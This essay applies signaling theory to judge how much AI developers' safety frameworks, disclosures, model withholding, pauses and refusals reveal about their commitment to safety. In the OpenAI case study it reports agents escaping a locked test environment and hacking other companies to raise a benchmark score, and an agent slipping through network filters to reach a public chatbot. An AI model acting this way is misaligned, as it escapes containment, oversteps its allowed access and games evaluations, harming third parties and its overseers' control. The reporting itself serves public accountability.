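*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

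One explanation for why developers withhold test results is that listeners don't know which results exist. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers withhold information that would cost nothing to release because a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Suppose that scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 90, with higher scores meaning safer models. Of twelve developers, three never ran the test, and their models would have averaged 45. The other nine ran it, and three of them scored below 30, averaging 15. If those three stay silent, they and the three that never ran the test average 30, so a well-informed listener will assume a score of 30 for each. Developers therefore gain by hiding scores below 30 and publishing higher ones.

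A promise can be useful even without a penalty for breaking it. If a developer says in advance which tests it will run and when it will publish the results, listeners know that the evidence should exist, and the developer can no longer stay silent and pass for one that never tested. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a set date had this advantage.

Another explanation for silence is that disclosure has drawbacks even for a developer with decent results. The Transparency Index points out that publishing capability scores helps sell a model, whereas reporting risks could invite lawsuits. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers bypass them, and that developers may be reluctant to release stress tests that make those safeguards look weak. An outsider can't easily tell whether a developer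 is staying silent for a legitimate reason, such as security, or to hide poor results.

Listeners are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players were not skeptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public gets little such feedback about AI because it rarely finds out what a silent developer knew.

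Published results have a further weakness because the developer usually chooses them. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart of projected lifetime costs that favors one model. Even if the chart is accurate, a sensible buyer wonders what other charts the salesman chose not to show. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes the same problem with AI suppliers, which can highlight flattering benchmarks and underreport limitations. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage writes that outsiders need confidence that a developer's statements about risk are both complete and accurate. Completeness is harder for outsiders to check than accuracy.

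Someone other than the developer could decide which findings are published. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed limiting what a developer can remove from an evaluator's report. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the proposal, a developer could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material, along with other people's confidential information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. That would help a good deal, but a finding that the company's security is poor would be a difficult case because it is both unfavorable and security-sensitive.

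A favorable test result should change what a listener believes if the developer named the test beforehand and an outsider can repeat it or vouch for it. A result that the developer picked afterwards and that nobody can reproduce is only slightly more informative than talk. An unfavorable result deserves attention either way, because the developer could have withheld it.

### Admissions, and warnings that double as advertising

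The same reasoning applies to admissions in general. People believe statements against the speaker's interest because a speaker with nothing to confess would not have made them. An admission deserves more weight the more it hurts the speaker. Anthropic lost almost nothing by acknowledging that it finished a round of tests three days late, so the acknowledgment is weak evidence that it would admit to something serious. Karnofsky's remark that he felt enormous pressure to find Anthropic's models below the danger line deserves more weight, because it casts doubt on the company's tests and makes no product look better. But he used it to argue for dropping the pledge, so it was not purely against Anthropic's interest.

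Warnings about the power of AI are harder to judge, because they can attract investors and customers as well as regulators. In April 2026, after Anthropic unveiled a model it considered too powerful for general release, Amodei repeated his warning that AI could cause a serious employment crisis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). A commentary in ScheerPost (2026) argued that investors may think Anthropic is worth a trillion dollars if its latest model could destroy the internet.

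The objection that developers have a sales motive for their warnings is a good one, but it proves less than critics tend to assume. If a developer would have issued a warning whether or not it was true, a listener should ignore the warning and judge the danger by the other evidence, without counting the sales motive as evidence that the danger is unreal.

Crawford and Sobel's model gives a rough estimate of how much a moderate sales motive matters. Suppose the developer cares more about impressing investors than about avoiding strict rules, so it wants people to overestimate the danger by 0.1. The boundary then moves from 0.7 down to 0.3. "High danger" now covers everything above 0.3, and a listener who hears it should expect a danger of 0.65. That is less than the 0.85 in the earlier case, but still more than the 0.5 the listener started with. If the developer wants to exaggerate by 0.25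 or more, the warning carries no information. A company that profits from alarm but says a particular model is harmless deserves more belief than a company that always says so.

It is unclear which way AI companies lean overall. Axios cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and a Gallup survey in which only 22% of Generation Z were excited about it. Altman said the gloom had not helped. He was criticizing a competitor, but if he is right, warnings are a rather poor way to win over consumers, even if they impress investors. The companies also know things the public does not. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that their staff work with unreleased models, while most people judge AI by the products they have tried.

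I think the most useful question about a warning is whether it would help sell the product. "Our model can find security flaws that no human has found" is a warning that also advertises the model well. "Our monitoring missed what the model was doing" and "we could not stop a determined thief from taking the weights" would not help sell it. Such admissions should shift a listener's beliefs considerably, and much more than general talk of AI's awesome power.

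A warning's credibility also depends on the speaker's position. Fortune (2026) cites warnings from people who had left their jobs, including Geoffrey Hinton, who quit Google in 2023, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Someone who gives up a job no longer gains from making the former employer's product sound powerful. But leaving doesn't remove every motive, since Leike went on to work for Anthropic, a rival.

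### Forecasts and comparisons

A developer's forecast of what its models will do in two years is cheap talk until the two years are up. After that, anyone can check it if it named a date and something to measure. "Transformative AI is coming soon" names neither, so it can't be checked. Developers also have incentives to skew their forecasts. One raising money has a reason to predict fast progress, and one fighting a bill has a reason to predict that dangerous capabilities are far off. A forecast is therefore more informative when it goes against the developer's interests at the time.

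Comparisons can be more believable than absolute claims. Wolitzky's notes give the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, so the buyer should ignore any claim that both goods are excellent. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and in the example an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Likewise, a regulator learns very little from "our models are safe," but "we are more worried about biological misuse than about cyberattacks" may help it decide where to look first. The regulator should believe the comparison only if rules on biology and cyberattacks would cost the developer about the same. If cyber rules would cost much more, the developer could point to biology just to avoid them.

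## Finding the parts of a commitment that cost something

A developer's sacrifices can be better evidence of its commitment to safety than its statements are. But even a large sacrifice isn't evidence of that commitment if a careless developer would have made it too.

### When a cost is informative

The economist Michael Spence worked out the condition in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), a paper about employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker, who finds studying easier, only ½. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else, so that getting y units raises a worker's pay by 1. Those units cost a less able worker y, which isn't worth it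 if y is above 1. They cost a more able worker y/2, which is worth it as long as y is below 2. If y is between 1 and 2, only the more able workers get educated, and employers are right to pay them more.

Now suppose that being believed to be careful is worth 3 to a developer, and that delaying a release by five months loses 5 in sales. A careful developer uses the time to make the model safer, which it values at 3, so its net loss from the delay is 2. A careless developer places no value on the extra safety and loses the full 5. Delaying therefore gains the careful developer 3 − 2 = 1, but it would leave the careless one worse off by 5 − 3 = 2, so the careless one releases on time. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the two types act differently and observers can tell them apart by whether they delay.

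Each month of delay costs the careless developer 1 and the careful one 0.4. A one-month delay would leave both better off, so both would delay, and the public could not tell which was careful. The delay must exceed three months to deter the careless developer, and the careful one will accept up to seven and a half months.

As customers and governments pay more for safety, any given sacrifice becomes weaker evidence. If a reputation for safety becomes worth 6, the careless developer gains 1 from a five-month delay and copies it. The delay would then have to exceed six months to tell the two developers apart.

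The reward for being trusted may also be larger for the careless type. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that making a sacrifice up front works badly as a signal, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does. It can make the sacrifice, wait until it is dominant and then attack. They add that sacrifices that look large today may be trivial next to what powerful AI would later bring, and that a government's intentions may change after it has sent the signal. Developers have similar problems, since a company can change its leaders and a much better model could be worth far more than any past sacrifice. But a developer would still have to deal with courts, regulators and customers, so the argument applies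 to developers only in part.

Real acts seldom separate careful developers cleanly from careless ones, so it helps to ask how likely a developer indifferent to safety would have been to do the same thing. In the earlier group, three developers in ten are careful. If nine in ten careful developers would perform some act and three in ten careless ones would, seeing it should raise a listener's belief that the developer is careful from 30% to 56%. If eight in ten careless developers would perform it, the belief should rise only to 33%, however much the act cost.

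### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon divided costly signals into sunk costs, which the sender incurs immediately whatever happens later, and tied hands, which impose a cost only if the sender backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this division combines two distinctions, when the sender incurs the cost and whether its size depends on what the sender does later. Separating them gives four kinds of costly signal.

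| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Training time lost during a pause |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Public anger at a company that drops a pledge to test its models |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Computing power for monitoring, month after month |
| Reducible | Now, but keeping the promise recovers some of it | A secure facility, built early, that a promised safeguard will need |

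Reducible costs are the least intuitive kind. Quek gives the example of someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. The packing is wasted effort if she stays, but it makes leaving easier. Likewise, suppose a developer promises to train its next model only in a secure facility and builds the facility now. It has already paid part of the cost of keeping its promise, and it would waste that money if it trained the model elsewhere.

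Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between signaling and commitment, which scholars had often confused. A sunk cost can reveal what kind of developer incurred it, but it doesn't change what that developer will want later. Tying hands, which means accepting a penalty for breaking the promise, does change what the developer will want, as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer. This puts little burden on an honest developer, which never incurs the penalty, but it works only if the penalty follows a breach and exceeds the gain from it.

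A developer that commits to installments may later stop paying them. Quek notes that a sender who can stop may need to tie its hands to make the installments believable. A promise to spend a fixed share of computing power on safety every year is therefore weaker evidence than the same amount already spent.

Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a story in which Country X threatens war over a piece of territory, and varied the cost of the threat on a scale where 0 meant costless and 10 extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

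| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it by following through. High sunk costs and tied hands helped, but the effect of high installments, compared with a costless threat, was too small to distinguish from chance. The numbers are best compared only within a row because the wording alone had a large effect. The four costless threats were logically the same, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45.

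Other experiments have produced mixed results on how well audiences read such signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that both of Fearon's kinds of signal changed how members of the Israeli parliament judged a country's resolve. But Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found that more resolved players were more likely to sink costs, yet their opponents did not back down as the senders expected. A careful developer could therefore make a real sacrifice and still not be believed. None of these experiments involved companies.

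### How CSET read Claude and GPT-4

The best-known attempt to apply this theory to AI companies is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. One of their case studies compared Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which reported on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

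Anthropic had trained the first Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had started a rush to market. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner read the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic had given up revenue to avoid adding to the race. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. They also saw costs in OpenAI's system card, including the work of producing it and the embarrassment of listing the model's faults. But they thought the card worked less well as a signal of the company's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

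The reading of Claude's delayed release in *Decoding Intentions* now looks too generous. A loss is evidence of a developer's priorities only to the extent that the developer expected it, and in 2022 few people knew how much money a chatbot could make. A small company without a consumer product also had ordinary reasons to wait. Outsiders could hardly have noticed the delay at the time, because they learned of it mainly from Anthropic's own account. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* itself warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional.

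The criticism of OpenAI deserves some extra weight because it came partly from Toner, who was on OpenAI's board. Altman objected to the paper, and Toner left the board after its failed attempt to remove him that November.

System cards have since become routine, so publishing one is now less informative. It matters more whether a reader can follow the reasoning. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares cards from GPT-4 onward, argues that a serious card lets an outsider trace the path from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to a safeguard and the risk that remains. Otherwise the reader gets a summary of the company's judgment. Candor also varies within a card. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had become worse at resisting hidden malicious instructions, but "quietly beneath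 a reassuring headline". The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Admitting a fault where few people will look is easier for a company than admitting it in the announcement.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had developed, but did not offer the model to the public. *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defenses before less responsible groups had similar models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades.

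Keeping Mythos off general sale cost Anthropic the revenue from everyone who would have paid for the model and could not. Anyone could see the restriction, but only Anthropic could estimate the lost revenue. The amount depended partly on how many customers Anthropic had the computing power to serve, which outsiders also could not see.

A careless developer would have had several reasons to limit the release of Mythos too. If criminals had used the model to break into hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably a political backlash. A limited release also lets a company short of computing power serve its most valuable customers first. Another reason is publicity, which Altman saw as the motive for Anthropic's warnings.

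These motives explain a short delay better than a long one. The publicity comes mostly at the start, while the lost sales grow each month, especially once rivals sell comparable models. So Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was modest evidence of care when it was announced, and would become stronger evidence the longer Anthropic kept to it despite that competition.

It was also evidence about Anthropic's inclinations rather than the force of its written promises. The promises to delay that remained in its policy concerned AI that speeds up AI research, and did not require the company to withhold a model for being good at hacking.

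### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon had made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, which Patell and Guest cite as a sign of its interest in AI for military use. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could also drive away other military contractors. Amodei refused the demand in a public statement on February 26. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

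Outsiders could observe this penalty unusually well because the other party to the dispute imposed it publicly and had no wish to make Anthropic look principled. A company of Anthropic's size could bear losing the award. The label was the greater danger, and Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused.

Publicity is again the main rival explanation, since the refusal impressed many consumers and probably helped with recruitment. But Anthropic could not have been sure of those benefits, whereas the government had already told it what the punishment would be. A developer indifferent to how the military used its models would very likely have accepted the terms. Of the acts considered here, the refusal is the strongest evidence that a company will accept a loss on principle.

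The refusal concerned a narrower principle than "safety", however. It is evidence that Anthropic will lose money over how customers use its models, but much weaker evidence that it would stop building a dangerous model while its rivals carried on. Anthropic had withdrawn its general pledge to pause only days earlier. A developer can be more careful about one kind of harm than another, so a listener should check whether each sacrifice supports the specific promise being made.

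### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI's pauses come closest to what a pause pledge describes. In July 2026 the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

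OpenAI paused work a second time after a smaller escape. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

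OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is less than 20% of the company's whole budget. An OpenAI spokesperson said customers would not pay for this directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The weeks lost to delays are a sunk cost, while the monitoring is an installment cost that OpenAI could cut later.

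Outsiders couldn't inspect OpenAI's computers to check its announcements. They mostly had to take the company's word for which runs had stopped and for how long, because it had no agreements with embedded outside evaluators until November.

Another explanation for the pause is that the incidents left OpenAI little choice. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the second announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, while lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. Even a developer indifferent to the public would want to stop its software from breaking into other companies, so halting the affected run is almost no evidence that OpenAI cares about the public.

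OpenAI's wider measures are better evidence. It stopped other runs that had not misbehaved, and it held back its largest one after the two-week pause ended. Its new rules also make stopping more likely next time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure in which staff get an alert within 30 minutes of monitoring tools detecting a problem, and must pause the run if they cannot dismiss the alert within another 30. By November OpenAI was training models without internet access and could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. These systems involve a reducible cost in Quek's sense, because OpenAI has already paid for them and they make it cheaper to keep a promise to stop.

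It is harder to say whether OpenAI's written framework had any effect. In August the company cited early signs that its next model, Astra, might be at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, where its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development. OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* on September 1. The company's conduct therefore fit its promise. But the breach had already given it a strong reason to stop, so outsiders can't tell how much the promise added. A pause after a worrying test result, with no incident and no angry lawmakers, would have been much stronger evidence that the promise had an effect.

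The pauses may also have brought OpenAI some advantages. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that, in a later proposal for shared industry rules, the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause. A company that has stopped once has more standing to ask its rivals to stop too. Pausing could still have put OpenAI at a real disadvantage, but the company had more to gain from it than safety alone.

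### Sorting the contents of a safety framework

The same question can be put to each part of a framework:

| Part of the framework | What it costs the developer | Would a careless developer do it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying or halting a model | Sales, and ground lost to rivals | Rarely, unless an incident forces it or the model is not ready |
| Withholding a finished model | Sales | Often for a few weeks, seldom for long |
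| Refusing profitable uses | Contracts, and sometimes retaliation | Rarely |
| Securing model weights | Staff, equipment and slower research | Yes, up to the point where it protects the company's own property |
| Containing and monitoring models in training | Computing power and delays | Partly, to avoid another public incident |
| Publishing a system card | Staff time and some embarrassment | Usually, if it can choose what to emphasize |
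| Stating principles and intentions | Almost nothing | Yes |

Security spending, even when it is large, is easy to overrate as a sign of commitment, because a company whose model weights are worth billions will protect them for its own sake. The informative part is whatever it spends beyond that to prevent harms that would fall mostly on other people. Outsiders can seldom tell how much of the spending is of this second kind.

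A clause that promises a delay is just words until the developer delays something, and the same is true of a promise to follow new procedures. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called the most rigorous form, a full safety case, an "aspirational north star". Writing this cost OpenAI almost nothing. The requirement will start to cost it money when a training run is ready before its safety case and the computers have to stand idle.

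## What a published safety framework reveals once every developer has one

When Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, no law required one, so publishing set the company apart. By late 2026 most leading Western developers had a framework, and California required the largest developers to publish theirs. Having a framework is now much weaker evidence that a developer is careful, though some of the contents may still be informative.

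### Why careless developers publish too

Suppose again that a reputation for care is worth 3 to a developer, and that writing and publishing a framework costs any developer 0.5 in staff time and legal advice. If listeners treat a framework as proof of care, careful and careless developers both gain 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 by publishing, so both publish.

Listeners who gave each developer a 30% chance of being careful can then update their belief with Bayes' rule. The rule divides the chance that a developer is careful and publishes by the chance that it publishes at all:

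(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

Listeners' belief that a developer is careful stays at 30%, but developers still have a reason to publish. If a developer gains 3 when listeners are certain it is careful, a 30% belief is worth about 0.9 to it, which is more than the 0.5 that publishing costs. A developer that stayed silent would save the 0.5 but lose the 0.9 if listeners took its silence as proof of carelessness. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which careful and careless developers both keep publishing a document that doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

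Longer and more expensive frameworks would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Spence's condition requires a signal to be less worthwhile for a careless developer than for a careful one, but extra pages cost both the same.

### From four frameworks to a legal duty

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted four companies with a framework in September 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve in March 2025, just after the Seoul deadline, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found twelve in September 2026.

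So the pooling is incomplete. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM had only summarized its existing practices. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments.

The lack of a published framework is still somewhat informative about a company, especially Mistral, which competes for the same customers as developers that have published one. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese companies, which have less to gain from impressing Western regulators.

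The largest developers must now publish a safety framework. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The duty to have a framework applies to these larger companies, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also cover safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

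Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must review the framework at least once a year and send the office any update within five business days.

The California law grew directly out of the voluntary promises. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces the law's findings, which state that the major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice" but not all reported enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, said it would make voluntary commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

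A large developer that publishes a safety framework in California may only be obeying the law, so publication no longer distinguishes developers committed to safety from those that aren't. Promises that go beyond the legal requirements might still do so. Anthropic makes these promises easier to identify than most developers do, because it publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that follows the statute almost word for word in places. Readers can compare it with the Responsible Scaling Policy to see what the company has added by choice.

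### What one clause can tell a reader

Developers adopt different clauses, so a clause can still help distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Game theorists call this partial pooling. Suppose that 30 of 100 developers are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones adopt a particular clause. Then 27 careful developers and 42 careless ones have it, so the chance that a developer with the clause is careful is 27/69, or about 39%, up from 30%.

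When most developers have a clause, a reader learns more from its absence than from its presence. Here, only 3 careful developers lack the clause, compared with 28 careless ones, so a reader who finds it missing should lower the probability that the developer is careful to 3/31, or about 10%.

A clause that every framework contains, such as a procedure for updates, cannot distinguish careful developers from careless ones. In METR's December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the four companies without conditions for halting development were Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. On the invented rates above, this omission would be strong evidence of carelessness. But careful and careless developers may differ less in how often they include such conditions than those rates assume, since Anthropic had included them and withdrew its general pledge to pause two months after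 that version.

A long list of good clauses can also be weaker evidence than it looks. If developers chose each clause independently, two clauses like the one in the example would raise the belief from 30% to 49%. But a careless developer that copies a rival's framework gets both clauses at once, so the second adds almost no evidence.

### Scoring the contents

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for the organization SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a developer identifies risks, analyzes them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

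Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI got 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and no other developer scored above 18%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which may have made it easier for G42 to score well on SaferAI's criteria. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped the pause pledge. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices.

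A developer that copied the best of the twelve developers' provisions on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The largest gap is in governance, where the median was 20% and a developer that copied the best provisions would score 75%. G42 has a formal risk committee of executives, OpenAI has a standing advisory group that reviews safety reports, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Anthropic promises staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy.

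Adopting any one of these provisions requires far less sacrifice than halting a model, and each company can see that another has done it. A careful developer could have stood out by adopting all of them, but none had. The most likely explanation is that customers, investors and regulators were not rewarding better frameworks enough to make the effort worthwhile.

A developer that copied from existing frameworks would score only 28% on risk analysis. Every framework scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. A stated limit would make later loosening easy to see, so a careless developer has more reason than a careful one to avoid setting one. This clause is therefore among the most likely to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, but it can't yet, because no developer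 has a good version of it.

Published scores may also become less informative as developers respond to them. Stelling and colleagues gave their reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. This guidance is as useful to a developer that only wants a better score as to one that wants to manage risk better.

### Drafting and conduct

These scores measure what companies wrote, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a developer may do more or less than it publicly promises. xAI scored 75% for its commitment to keep disclosing its risk assessments, as high as any company. Yet it released its model Grok 4 without a system card, despite its commitment to share evaluation results. Grok 4's hacking abilities also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, which xAI published a month after releasing the model, no longer included those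 thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues reply that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold the developer to account, so a developer that leaves its good practices out has still fallen short. This is a fair defense of the scores as a measure of accountability, but not as a measure of how the developer behaves.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison between companies' safety frameworks and the risk assessments they carried out, because its panel of seven experts graded the two separately.

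| Company | Published framework | Grade for framework | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

All four companies without a framework failed on risk assessment, and all five with one did at least slightly better, so frameworks seem to accompany more testing. Among the top three, though, a better framework did not come with a better risk assessment grade.

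Even this comparison probably makes the documents look more informative than they are. The same experts assigned both sets of grades, relying largely on published material and the companies' own survey answers, so a company that documents its work well could do well in both. A good grade for testing is also weak evidence of other kinds of care. OpenAI had one of the three best testing grades, and it disclosed its agents' escape and hacking the month after the panel stopped collecting evidence.

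A framework's contents can also change without most readers noticing. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Including the new commitments lowers the share to just under half. A new reporting duty and a dropped promise to pause each count as one change, so neither figure shows whether the frameworks became stricter overall.

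The finding on disclosure is more useful for judging developers. When a company published an account of its revision, a reader of that account alone could not have identified 64% of the changes. The figure drops to 30% if an account gets credit for merely mentioning the kind of commitment that changed. Companies were also more open about strengthening commitments than weakening them. Readers could not have identified 70% of the weakenings from these accounts, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu used language models to check the coding, and they often disagreed about what counted as a clear announcement, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

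Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research. It removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A marked-up copy showing every edit would have revealed the change. Such a copy takes almost no effort to produce, but it is more awkward for a developer that wants to loosen its promises quietly, so publishing one is mildly informative about the developer's intentions. Only Anthropic publishes marked-up copies, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions. The exceptions include version 3.0, its largest revision.

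California requires a developer to justify a material change to its safety framework within 30 days, but doesn't require it to list every commitment it has altered. A developer can comply by explaining its new approach in general terms.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers the closest precedent. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies generally. In 1989 the main American trade association launched a program called Responsible Care and made every member adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

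In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. Their data came from a federal inventory to which factories must report toxic emissions, and covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

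Chemical firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. If the same were true of AI frameworks, a listener who learned that a developer had one should think slightly worse of that developer. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", so that outsiders can no longer tell the better firms from the worse ones.

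Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. It is therefore safer to conclude that joining did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

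Meanwhile, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox think the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it reduced pollution without making its own members cleaner.

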